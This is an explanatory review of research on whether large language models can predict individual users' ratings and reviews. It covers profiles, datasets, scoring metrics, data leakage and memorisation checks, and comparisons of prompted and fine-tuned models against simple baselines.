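# Can Large Language Models Simulate Individual Users' Ratings and Reviews?

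## What does it mean to simulate one person's ratings and reviews?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate text. For several years, researchers have used LLMs as stand-ins for people by describing a person in the input, asking a question, and treating the output as the answer that person would give. Ratings and reviews suit this kind of experiment well because sites such as Amazon, Yelp and Goodreads hold long records of what individual users thought of particular products, restaurants and books. A researcher can hide part of a user's record, ask a model to fill it in, and compare the result with what the user actually posted.

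Much of the interest comes from engineers who build recommender systems, the software that picks which films or products each user sees. Trying a new version on live customers is expensive, so they would like to test it on simulated customers first. In *More Than a Score* (2026), a model compares a user's past preferences with a candidate item and writes the feedback that user would likely give, which the recommender then uses to revise its suggestions. *SR-Agent* (2026) applies a similar idea to online shopping, where a model takes the customer's point of view and looks for defects in whole lists of recommendations.

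Market researchers want to test products and ideas on simulated customers before paying for a survey, or instead of paying for one. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists ten firms that already sell customer insight from such simulations. Developers of personalised assistants use simulated people to generate training data. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), researchers had models act as readers with different profiles, recorded which explanations of a fact-check each simulated reader preferred, and trained a rewriting system on those preferences.

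### The task

Suppose a reader has reviewed six books. A researcher withholds the sixth review and gives the model a prompt containing the other five and a description of the sixth book. In the prompt, the researcher asks the model for the star rating and review that this reader would give the book. The reader actually gave it two stars and complained that the detective solves the case by luck. The researcher then checks how closely the model's rating and review match the real ones.

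Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, write the numerical half of this task as

$$o_u = M(I, x_u, p_u), \qquad y'_u = f_I(o_u).$$

Here $u$ is the reader, $M$ the model, $I$ the instruction and $x_u$ the description of the sixth book. The profile $p_u$ is the information about the reader included in the prompt. The raw output $o_u$ may contain other text, so an extraction rule $f_I$ pulls out the predicted rating $y'_u$, which the researchers compare with the real one. Their test sets follow the five-plus-one pattern exactly, with 1,000 cases for books and 1,000 for recipes. They grade only the rating, though in some runs the model first writes an imaginary review to improve its prediction.

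*PeReGrINE* (Au and Lin, 2026) requires a model to generate a review's rating, title and body. Au and Lin point out that the text must be right about the item and also sound like the reviewer. For a book review, a model that receives only the reviewer's history may match their tone but get the book wrong. If it receives only the book's description, it may write a review that could have come from anyone.

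A simulated review doesn't have to match the real one word for word, because the same user might write "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next and mean the same thing by both (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *HUMANLM*). A simulated review of the detective novel could succeed without sharing a sentence with the real one, provided it contains the complaint about luck. If it left that complaint out, it could fail even if it matched the reader's punctuation perfectly.

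The rules for what stays hidden need care. Au and Lin allow only evidence that predates the target review. Some earlier set-ups searched for background material using fragments of the target review, which can leak the answer, and Au and Lin avoid this. They do allow other customers' earlier reviews of the same item. This is realistic, because a real shop would have them, but it makes a good score harder to interpret. If forty earlier reviewers disliked the detective novel, a prediction of two stars may not depend on anything about this reader.

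The hidden answer should also come from a real person. *AgentSociety Challenge* (Yan, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 295 teams registered to build simulators of users or recommenders for them, with data from Yelp, Amazon and Goodreads. The software blocked the entries from reading the true reviews. But the organisers scored entries against answers generated by other models in the development phase, and 40% of the answers in the final phase were still generated. They defend the choice by showing that entries which did well on generated answers also did well on real ones (a correlation of 0.97 in the user-simulation track). This supports the ranking of the entries, but it does not show how close even the best of them came to a real person.

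### Three different claims

People who say that a model "simulates users" may mean that its output looks human, that its simulated users as a group resemble the real users as a group, or that each simulated user matches the real user it represents. People often take evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

A simulated message can be plausible for a user without resembling what the user actually wrote. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to write chat messages and Reddit comments that a judge could not tell from the real user's. When they showed people a user's history with one real and one generated message, the people picked the generated chat message as the real one 57% of the time. That is a strong result on human-likeness, but weak evidence that the generated messages matched the real ones in content.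 Wang and colleagues scored agreement with the real message separately, and the two scores can differ. On Reddit, GPT-5 covered the real users' points comparatively well, but its long-winded style made it look less human.

The claim that language models can simulate groups is older than the claim that they can simulate individuals. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) traces it to Argyle and colleagues, who gave a model the social and demographic backgrounds of real survey respondents and reproduced the spread of opinion in many subgroups. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples" and the resemblance "algorithmic fidelity". *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) runs a similar check on reviews. It used two models, each playing 32 buyer personas, to review 120 Amazon products, which produced 7,680 reviews. The average simulated rating of a product correlated at 0.60 with the real average. The overall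 distribution of ratings had roughly the right shape, with a mean of 3.96 or 3.86 stars, depending on the model, against a real mean of 4.20. The study compared product averages and overall distributions, but did not test whether the simulation matched any individual customer's rating.

The individual match measures whether a simulation predicts each person's own rating. If one reader gave the detective novel five stars and another gave it one, a simulation that swaps their ratings gets the average and the distribution right but is off by four stars for each reader. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) makes the general point that shuffling predicted answers among people leaves every statistic about the crowd unchanged but removes the link to individuals.

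A simulator can get a group's average right without getting any individual right. Accuracy for the group and accuracy for individuals can even move in opposite directions. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a case where a more complete profile brought the predicted distribution closer to the truth but made individual predictions worse, because errors in the totals canceled out. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compared simulated and recorded office routines on 13 measures of distribution, and on all 13 the error looked smaller after averaging over people.

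To simulate an individual user, a language model has to match that person's own ratings and reviews, and few studies test whether it does. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents. By their criteria, 35 checked only average answers, 11 also checked the spread, and six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. Even those six used measures on which a model can score well by making the same guess for everyone. A firm that only wants to know how much people will like a new shampoo on average doesn't need accurate predictions for each person, but a recommender does because it has to tailor its suggestions to each customer. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly reports both the error on individual ratings and the overall pattern.

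### What goes into the profile

The least detailed profile is a demographic persona, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio with two children. It is easy to create and applies to anyone, but Wang and colleagues note that two people with identical demographics can hold sharply different opinions. This is probably true of their opinions on detective novels too.

A self-description, such as "I like slow, atmospheric crime fiction", gives the model more direct evidence of a reader's taste. In *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023) collected such statements from users, along with lists of items they liked and their ratings of recommended and random items, to compare the two sources. Researchers also combine sources. The prompt templates in *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, range from one with no user information,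 through one with demographics, to one with demographics, the user's own statement of preferences and a model-written summary of the user's past conversations.

A prompt can include the user's past ratings and reviews. Ryu and Yanaka compare two kinds of user profile. One contains descriptions of five items and the score the user gave each, and the other adds the user's reviews of those items. The reviews might help because a score alone doesn't show why the user gave it. Two stars for a thriller could mean that the reader hates thrillers or that they found this one's ending silly.

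Longer histories can be impractical to use in full. The 209 Amazon customers in Wu and colleagues' book data wrote an average of 192 reviews each, so the researchers had a model condense at most the first 20 into a written summary of likely demographics, interests and ways of writing. Wang and colleagues supply both a summary and some of the raw history. Au and Lin reduce a reviewer's style to 11 numbers, including average sentence length, the density of punctuation and how often the person writes "I", and use these to choose which old reviews go into the prompt. An earlier system called RecAgent, which *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation* uses for comparison, goes further and sorts each user into one of five types, such as "explorer" or "critic". Each of these methods discards information, which may include details like the remark about lucky detectives.

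The richest profiles come from surveys. Toubia and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans about 500 questions on demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and more, which took an average of nearly two and a half hours each. A model that receives most of one person's answers and must predict the rest is a digital twin of that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines the twin by its task of answering new questions as that individual would, and acknowledges that no set of inputs captures a whole person.

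Knowing more about a person doesn't always help predict their rating. Ahn and colleagues separate a person's general tendency to answer high or low from their reaction to a specific item. Someone may, for example, like jazz and dislike cilantro more than most people do. A profile can help predict such a reaction only if it contains something relevant to the item. By that reasoning, five of a person's book reviews could predict their sixth better than 500 answers about personality and money.

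### Prompting, fine-tuning and the older way

Prompting leaves the model as its developer released it and puts everything specific to the user in the input. In fine-tuning, researchers train the model further on real users' behaviour so that it gets better at generating a user's response from their profile. They do not usually train a separate model for each person. Wang and colleagues, for instance, tested their fine-tuned model on users who were not in its training data, so anything specific to those users still had to come from their profiles.

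In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce users' real responses. In fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses and is rewarded for those that score higher. Wu and colleagues use another LLM to score how well the output agrees with what the user actually expressed. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that prompting remains the dominant approach and lists concerns about it. The prompted models have usually been trained as helpful assistants, and a good assistant is more polite, agreeable and even-tempered than a disappointed reader.

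Recommender systems predicted ratings long before language models did, mostly by collaborative filtering, which finds patterns in a large table of users' ratings. If people whose past ratings resemble the reader's disliked the detective novel, the system predicts that the reader will dislike it too. Matrix factorization, a standard form of the method, learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item, and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For a reader with the numbers (2, 0.5) and a book with (1, 3), it would predict 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 stars. The method needs no review text or book description, but it needs plenty of ratings and works badly for new users and new items, which is known as the cold-start problem. A language model might have an advantage here because it can draw on the book's description and on what five reviews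 reveal about their author.

### Where the real ratings come from

Most of this research draws on a handful of public collections.

| Source | What it records | Rating scale | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 32M | Film ratings and short tags, no reviews | 0.5 to 5 stars, in half stars | 32 million ratings, 200,948 users |
| Amazon Reviews 2023 | Product ratings, review titles and texts, dates | 1 to 5 stars | 571.5 million reviews, 54.5 million users |
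| Yelp Open Dataset | Ratings and reviews of local businesses | 1 to 5 stars | Almost 5 million reviews in 2017, about 7 million later |
| Goodreads | Book ratings and shelves, some review texts | 1 to 5 stars | About 104.7 million ratings, 15.7 million review texts |
| IMDb (the Per-MPST set) | Film plots, ratings and reviews | 1 to 10 | Varies with the number of past reviews supplied |

MovieLens, run by the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota, includes only users who have rated at least 20 films and provides no demographic information about them. It has no review texts, so it can only be used to test predicted stars. The Amazon collection from McAuley Lab is far larger and has nearly everything the task requires, including the time of each review, so studies can enforce a cutoff. Yelp (2017) released its own data for personal and educational use, and a listing on Google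 Dataset Search gives the later total. McAuley Lab's *Goodreads Datasets* come from public shelves that the lab collected in late 2017. Ryu and Yanaka take their film reviews from Per-MPST, which other researchers built from IMDb. Its ratings use a ten-point scale, so an error of one point is smaller than an error of one star out of five, which matters when comparing errors across studies.

These records capture only a selection of users' real behaviour. Goodreads has about 15 review texts for every 100 ratings, so a study of written reviews leaves out most of what readers rated. Ryu and Yanaka keep only book and recipe reviews of at least 200 characters in their main tests, and acknowledge that people who write at length may not represent other users. High ratings also dominate some of the data. In a sample of 100 beauty product reviews that Au and Lin used, 54 gave five stars, so a model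 that always predicted five stars would be 54% accurate without distinguishing between users.

Another weakness of public data is that the model may have been trained on the sixth review, even if the prompt leaves it out. Ryu and Yanaka acknowledge that some of the models they tested finished training after the datasets were released, and that memorised reviews could have affected their results. The safest remedy is to use responses written after the model was trained. Wu and colleagues did this in part of their work, asking 111 participants to write new replies to Reddit posts and then compare them with the simulated ones.

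## How is a predicted rating scored against the rating the person gave?

Suppose a researcher hides a reader's ratings of five books: 5, 5, 4, 5 and 2. Model A predicts five stars for every book. Model B predicts 4, 4, 3, 4 and 1, which is one star too low each time. Either model can score better, depending on how the researcher combines the errors.

### Four ways to score the same predictions

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the prediction and the real rating. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end. With $y_i$ for the real rating of book $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction and $n$ for the number of hidden ratings,

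$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}.$$

Model A misses by 0, 0, 1, 0 and 3 stars, which gives an MAE of 0.8 and an RMSE of 1.41. Model B misses by one star every time, so it gets 1.0 on both. Model A has the lower MAE but the higher RMSE, because its three-star miss on the detective novel contributes 9 of its total squared error of 10.

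MAE and RMSE also favor different guesses when a model is unsure. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the reader will give a book five stars and a 20% chance that they will give it two. The best guess under MAE is the median, five, because it has the lowest expected absolute error. The best guess under RMSE is the mean, 4.4, which has the lowest expected squared error because it allows for the less likely low rating.

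Neither measure directly tests whether a model can tell the books this reader liked from the ones they didn't. Spearman's rank correlation does. It replaces the real ratings with their ranks $r_i$ and the predictions with their ranks $s_i$, gives tied values their average rank, and correlates the two:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}.$$

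Model B puts the books in the right order, so its correlation is 1. Model A gives all five books the same rank, so the formula divides by zero and its correlation is undefined.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, needs a dividing line between liked and disliked items. Kang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, draw it at four stars. If $P$ is the set of liked items and $N$ the set of others, AUC is the share of liked–disliked pairs in which the liked item has the higher prediction, with ties counting half:

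$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{i \in P}\sum_{j \in N}\left(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i > \hat{y}_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j]\right).$$

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table also includes a third model that always predicts 4.2, the mean of the five real ratings.

| Predictions | MAE | RMSE | Spearman | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always 5 | 0.80 | 1.41 | undefined | 0.5 |
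| Model B: one star too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always 4.2 | 0.96 | 1.17 | undefined | 0.5 |

Model B would work well for recommending this reader's next book, but not for forecasting the book's average star rating.

Real models can also rank differently on MAE and RMSE. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Flan-T5-Base, on Amazon book ratings in two ways. When they trained it to choose one of the five star values, it had the lowest MAE of any method they compared (0.47), but its RMSE of 0.99 was worse than the 0.95 they got by predicting the overall average rating for every book. When they trained it to output a number with the smallest squared error, its MAE rose to 0.53, but its RMSE fell to 0.84 and its AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82.

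Prompted models usually answer in whole stars rather than values like 4.4, which hurts their RMSE. Dai, Zhou and Joachims (2024), in *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation*, attribute part of their models' error to this. When Ryu and Yanaka had two models write an imaginary review before rating a film, the predicted ratings spread out more, which improved the rank correlation but worsened the RMSE.

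Researchers also have to decide what to do with an answer that isn't a single rating, such as "4 or 4.5". Dai and colleagues replace unusable answers with the average rating in the training data, while Ryu and Yanaka leave them out. Under the first rule, the score of a model that often fails to give a usable answer depends partly on that average.

### What the score has to beat

Whether an RMSE of 1.0 is good depends on how much the ratings vary. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, ChatGPT had an RMSE of about 1.01 on both film and book ratings. This was better than predicting the global average rating for films, which had an RMSE of 1.16, but worse than doing so for books, because book ratings vary less. The study's results for four standard baselines show how well ratings can be predicted from very little information.

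| Baseline | What it predicts | Films, RMSE | Books, RMSE | Books, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global average | The mean of all ratings | 1.16 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Item average | The mean rating of that item | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| User average | The mean of the user's own past ratings | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Matrix factorization | The product of learned user and item numbers | 0.96 | 1.80 | 0.76 |

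A model that is no more accurate than the item's average rating may have learned only the item's reputation, and one that is no more accurate than the user's average may have learned only that this person rates generously.

The user average's AUC of 0.80 on books deserves some suspicion, since this baseline uses no information about the book. Kang and colleagues pool all users, so many of the pairs compare a book that a generous rater liked with one that a harsh rater disliked, and the user average does well on those pairs. For a single reader, it gives every book practically the same score and can't rank them. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC both overall and for individual users. Three of its systems scored between 0.80 and 0.82 overall on Amazon books, but only 0.61 to 0.64 at the user level.

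Matrix factorization is a weak baseline when it is trained on few ratings. On the Amazon data, it had fewer than ten training ratings per user on average, and its RMSE was far worse than that of always predicting the global average. Ryu and Yanaka trained theirs only on the profile ratings in their test set, about 3,500 for films, whereas Kang and colleagues used 882,002. Beating matrix factorization trained on so little data doesn't show that a language model would beat a working recommender.

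Simple baselines are especially hard to beat when ratings cluster at five stars. In Ryu and Yanaka's data, the standard deviation of a single user's ratings averaged only 0.44 stars for recipes and 0.74 for books. On both datasets, predicting each user's average rating outperformed the language models, even when the models were given the user's past reviews.

Lowering a prediction from five stars to four adds one star of error if the reader gives five and removes one star of error if they give anything less. The change therefore lowers the expected MAE only when the chance of a rating below five is more than half. If a reader gives five stars 80% of the time, a model should predict five unless it has strong evidence that they will rate a particular book lower. Some error is also unavoidable, because people don't always give the same rating when they rate something again.

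### Which ratings to hide

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) classifies data splits as random, time-based, or fixed by a particular benchmark. Dai and colleagues split their data randomly. They sampled 300 MovieLens users with exactly 150 ratings each, put a random selection of each user's ratings in that user's profile, and tested on films they had left out. A profile built this way can include films that the user rated years after the test film.

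Researchers often hide each person's last rating instead, which is called leave-one-out. This keeps each user's own ratings in order but ignores the order across users. Suppose our reader posted their last review in 2012, and the system predicts that rating after learning from reviews that other people posted in 2016. *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation* (2020) points out that random and leave-one-out splits both allow this use of later data. A single cutoff date for everyone prevents it. Kang and colleagues sorted all the ratings by time, trained on the first 90% and tested on a sample of the rest.

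Most recommender research doesn't use a global cutoff. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 papers on predicting a user's next item and found that 77.3% used leave-one-out splits and 16% used a global cutoff. It also found that the choice of split can change which system scores highest. Training on future data sometimes improves accuracy and sometimes harms it, according to earlier work described in *Next Period Recommendation Reality Check* (2021), so readers can't simply discount the scores. However, a global cutoff usually leaves fewer users to test on.

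With a prompted language model, future information can enter through the profile, an item average, or other customers' later reviews. Researchers can control all three, but they have much less control over the model's training data.

### Could the model have seen the answer?

If a model's training text included the review of the detective novel, a correct prediction of two stars might be recall.

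Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tested nine GPT and Llama models on MovieLens-1M, an older collection of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users. They told each model to act as the dataset, showed it a few examples, then gave it an ID number and asked for the matching record. GPT-4o returned the right title for 80.76% of the films and the right gender, age, occupation and postcode for 16.52% of the users. When asked to continue users' histories, it produced the right next film in 9.37% of cases. That last test checked only the user and the film, not the star rating, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o could recite anyone's rating.

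Later tests found much less recall of individual users. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search for better prompts for the two smallest Llama models. These prompts recovered up to 26% of the film records, compared with less than 3% in the earlier study by Di Palma and colleagues. But they recovered under 0.1% of the user and rating records, while the earlier study had reported 11 to 13% of users and about 6% of interactions. Better prompts seem unlikely to reduce recall of users, so the earlier figures may depend on details of the prompt.

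*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) used a more natural test, in which a model saw all of a user's history except the last item and had to name that item. Three models, not including GPT-4o, succeeded in 0.03% to 0.22% of cases on MovieLens-1M and showed no measurable recall on book or beauty data. These studies provide good evidence that some models have memorized the MovieLens film list, but only weak evidence that they can recite what individual users did.

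Di Palma and colleagues also argue that memorisation inflates performance. GPT-4o's first recommendation was a film from the user's hidden history 28% of the time, against 4% for the best conventional recommender. That gap looks suspicious, but larger models are better at most things, and models that recovered more interactions didn't always recommend better. Llama-3.3 70B recovered the smallest share of interactions of any model (2.08%), yet its first recommendation was right more often than that of Llama-3.1 405B, which recovered 8.32%.

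Zhang and colleagues got around this problem by leaking the data on purpose. They trained a language model on 10% of the target dataset, including some test cases, and used that model to build a recommender. They then compared the test cases that were in the training data with those that weren't.

| Dataset | Rise in AUC, seen cases | Rise in AUC, unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 29.3% | 2.6% |
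| Amazon books | 11.1% | 1.0% |

So leaked answers can greatly inflate a score, and nearly all of the gain comes from recalling those answers. The experiment doesn't measure how much leakage ordinary models have had. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound because they adjusted only a small set of added weights. That seems doubtful, since ordinary training may include a given record once among an enormous amount of other text, while such records were far more concentrated in their training data.

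*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) counted how many written Goodreads reviews appear in a public web collection that developers used to train the OLMo models. For the books the search could match, the collection contained about 132,000 of 16.1 million reviews, or 0.82%. Even if a model had memorized them all, it would gain fewer than one correct answer in a hundred on a random sample of the 16.1 million. Coverage was very uneven, though, and for about a third of the matched books the collection contained more than 5% of the reviews. Developers of closed models may also have trained on much more, including the downloadable datasets.

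A model can also benefit from its training data without recalling anyone's rating. Hundreds of opinions about the detective novel in that data would give it something like an item average, and some of those opinions may be newer than the rating being predicted. *SimUSER* (2025) limited a test to films whose genre the model got wrong, taking the error as a sign that the model was unfamiliar with them, and the RMSE rose for every method. The models could have been relying on recall, but they could also have lacked information about what the films were about, which is a fair basis for predicting whether someone will like them.

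Telling a model to ignore reviews it saw in training is unlikely to help. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a 2026 study of forecasting questions, models told to ignore information about later events kept an advantage on questions from before their training cutoff. The study recommends testing only on events after the cutoff. For ratings, the same rule would require reviews written after each new model's cutoff. Where the training text is public, as with OLMo, researchers can also search it for the hidden reviews and score the ones they find separately.

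### The items people never rate

Even with fresh data and a strict cutoff, the hidden ratings cover only things that people chose to use. Suppose our reader hates horror and never buys it. Their hidden ratings will contain no horror novels, so a model that would predict five stars for every horror novel scores the same as one that would correctly predict two. The user average also scores better than it would on books in general. It might be 4.2 for the crime novels this reader picks, which would be badly wrong for a book taken at random from the shop.

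Dai and colleagues offer indirect evidence that predicting what a person chooses and predicting how they rate it are different problems. They asked models which of two films a user had watched and rated, and separately which of two films the user had rated higher. The models made fewer errors on the first question, and kept improving on it as they saw more of the user's history. Popularity may explain part of this, because a famous film is a good guess for almost anyone. Dai and colleagues suggest that short profiles are better at capturing the kinds of film a person picks than the details that separate a high rating from a low one.

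If that's right, people do much of the sorting before they rate anything, and hidden ratings test only the finer distinctions that remain. This makes the test harder in one way, because a model has to distinguish between books the reader expected to like. But it also misses the largest mistakes a model could make, which matter a great deal for a recommender that scores a whole catalogue and much less for a publisher studying its existing readers.

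Researchers narrow the sample further with their own filters. Kang and colleagues, for example, used a version of the Amazon data that leaves out users and books with fewer than five ratings. To learn how people would rate things they didn't choose, researchers have to ask them, as Sanner, Balog and colleagues did with random items.

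## How accurately do prompted models predict individual ratings?

Kang and colleagues ran one of the first broad tests in 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They prompted ChatGPT, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and Google's Flan-U-PaLM. Each prompt listed a user's ten most recent ratings with basic details of each item, such as a film's title and genres, and asked for a single number as the predicted rating of a new item. The prompts contained no reviews. Because such large models were expensive to run, the researchers tested them on random samples of 2,000 ratings each from MovieLens-1M and Amazon books.

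| Method | Films, RMSE | Films, AUC | Books, RMSE | Books, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 1.008 | 0.679 | 1.008 | 0.678 |
| text-davinci-003, prompted | 1.046 | 0.695 | 0.889 | 0.742 |
| Flan-U-PaLM, prompted | 1.068 | 0.708 | 0.957 | 0.768 |
| User average | 1.020 | 0.727 | 0.853 | 0.805 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.955 | 0.773 | 1.796 | 0.764 |
| Transformer+MLP | 0.885 | 0.798 | 0.814 | 0.804 |
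| Flan-T5-Base, fine-tuned to choose a star value | 1.011 | 0.759 | 0.986 | 0.629 |
| Flan-T5-Base, fine-tuned to output a number | 0.919 | 0.795 | 0.841 | 0.818 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, fine-tuned to output a number | 0.898 | 0.804 | 0.830 | 0.831 |

On films, ChatGPT had a slightly lower RMSE than a baseline that averages each user's past ratings, but its MAE (0.82 against 0.80) and AUC were worse. Having the titles and genres gave it almost no advantage over that baseline. ChatGPT's results on books are somewhat suspect because the RMSE matches the film figure to four decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

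Transformer+MLP, a conventional neural network built by Kang and colleagues, predicted ratings more accurately than every prompted model on both datasets. It used the same item details and rating history as the language models, but it had also learned from hundreds of thousands of other people's ratings. Fine-tuning let language models learn from those ratings too. After fine-tuning, Flan-T5-XXL predicted ratings better than any prompted model, although it has only 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 175 billion for text-davinci-003. Kang and colleagues suggest that the prompted models lacked knowledge of how people rate on a particular site, since the same film can have different average ratings on different sites.

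Adding three worked examples to the prompt didn't fix this. The examples raised AUC in five of the six comparisons but made RMSE worse in all six.

### Adding what the person wrote

Ryu and Yanaka tested whether adding people's reviews to the prompt improves predictions. They used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and five open models. In addition to the book and recipe cases, they used 702 film cases, also with five past items each.

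The researchers compared three prompt formats. The first gives the model only the person's scores for past items, and the second adds the person's reviews. The third also tells the model to write the review it expects from this person before predicting the score.

The table gives the rank correlation for films in each format, with the RMSE on the ten-point scale in brackets.

| Model | Scores only | Scores and reviews | Writes a review first |
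|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.341 (2.35) | 0.488 (2.05) | 0.485 (2.07) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.340 (2.31) | 0.443 (2.04) | 0.390 (2.23) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.301 (2.49) | 0.388 (2.37) | 0.421 (2.27) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.265 (2.41) | 0.293 (2.28) | 0.305 (2.45) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.206 (2.50) | 0.237 (2.47) | 0.251 (2.46) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.163 (2.54) | 0.239 (2.38) | 0.274 (2.47) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.144 (2.30) | 0.198 (2.26) | 0.245 (2.26) |
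| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.140 (2.72) | 0.212 (2.43) | 0.241 (2.61) |

For comparison, the user average scored 0.231 (2.24) and matrix factorization 0.557 (2.09).

Adding reviews raised the rank correlation for all eight models on all three datasets, and lowered RMSE in 21 of the 24 cases. The largest gain in rank correlation was 0.147, for o3 on films, where its RMSE also fell by 13%. Ryu and Yanaka ran the open models six times each, and 14 of those models' 15 gains in rank correlation were statistically significant. They ran o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 only once, so the size of o3's gain is less certain. A model's memory of a film's reputation is unlikely to explain the gains, because the description of the new film was the same with and without reviews.

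The user average reached a correlation of 0.231 without any information about the film, because these correlations pool ratings from different people. It also had a lower RMSE than every model in the scores-only format. In the format with reviews, only o3 and GPT-4.1 had a lower RMSE than the user average.

Ryu and Yanaka emphasize that o3 had a lower RMSE than matrix factorization, which learned from far more ratings than the five in each prompt. But matrix factorization ranked the cases more accurately than any of the language models. It probably benefited from other people's ratings of the same films, which the prompts didn't include.

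Reviews also helped when the five past films were unlike the new one. Ryu and Yanaka split the film cases in half by how similar the past films were to the new one, and reviews raised the rank correlation for all eight models in the less similar half. For o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B, reviews of dissimilar films were more useful than scores alone for similar films. In another test with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, even a single past review helped. Reviews may help because they show what a person tends to complain about. For example, someone who dislikes detective films where the hero succeeds by luck may dislike the same thing in spy films.

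### Is the model using this person's text?

Reviews make the prompt longer and richer, which might help a model for reasons unrelated to the person. To check this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, Ryu and Yanaka kept each user's past film scores but replaced the accompanying reviews with unrelated reviews by other users. With the replacement reviews, the gain disappeared and accuracy fell.

The content of the reviews therefore affects these models' predictions, and extra text alone doesn't improve them. It is less clear that the models were learning about the user's taste. The swap could, for example, put a stranger's glowing review of a film next to the user's two-star rating of a novel. That contradiction could lower accuracy even if the model had learned nothing about the user from the original review. A stricter test would swap in another person's review of the same item with the same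 score.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters on Amazon ratings in *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* Here too, shuffling reviews made predictions worse when the prompt contained no worked examples. On video games, the MAE of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.84 to 1.02. But removing the reviews altogether generally improved that model's predictions. A drop in accuracy after shuffling therefore doesn't prove that the original reviews were useful, because the wrong reviews can make predictions worse even when the right ones don't help.

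The two studies may not conflict about whether reviews help. Tan, Zheng and colleagues used smaller models, and their prompts combined ten of the user's reviews with ten reviews of the item by other customers. They suspect that contradictory reviews, such as a five-star review full of complaints, distracted the models. Reviews helped slightly when the prompt included worked examples.

Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, shuffled each person's scores among the items that person had rated, instead of shuffling the text. The study used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4, and 24 past ratings from each of 400 people. Half of these people had rated coats in a shopping experiment, and the other half had rated films on MovieLens. Shuffling leaves each person's average unchanged, so a model that relies only on how harshly someone rates should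 do equally well with the original or the shuffled scores.

On coats, the shuffle raised MAE by 0.144 for Qwen and 0.205 for Phi-4, so both models had been using information about which coats people liked. On films, it raised MAE by only 0.020 and 0.029, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from zero. This may be partly because the film prompts gave genres but no titles. The shuffle also raised MAE by only 0.019 for a simple regression with the same information, which suggests that 24 scores labelled by genre contain little information about a person's taste in films.

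### Other ways of asking

People can also state their tastes directly, as users did in the earlier study by Sanner, Balog and colleagues. Ryu and Yanaka wanted to compare such statements with reviews but had no dataset containing both from the same people, so they had Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B condense each person's five reviews into a statement of at most 300 characters beginning "I like". Predictions from this statement alone were much worse than those from the reviews and scores. Adding the statement to the reviews and scores improved Gemma 3 12B's predictions for films but worsened predictions for the other combinations of model and dataset.

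This is only weak evidence against using self-descriptions written by real readers. A summary of five reviews can't add anything the reviews lack, and a 300-character limit removes most of their detail. A real reader might mention a preference that none of the five reviews shows, such as a dislike of detectives who solve cases by luck.

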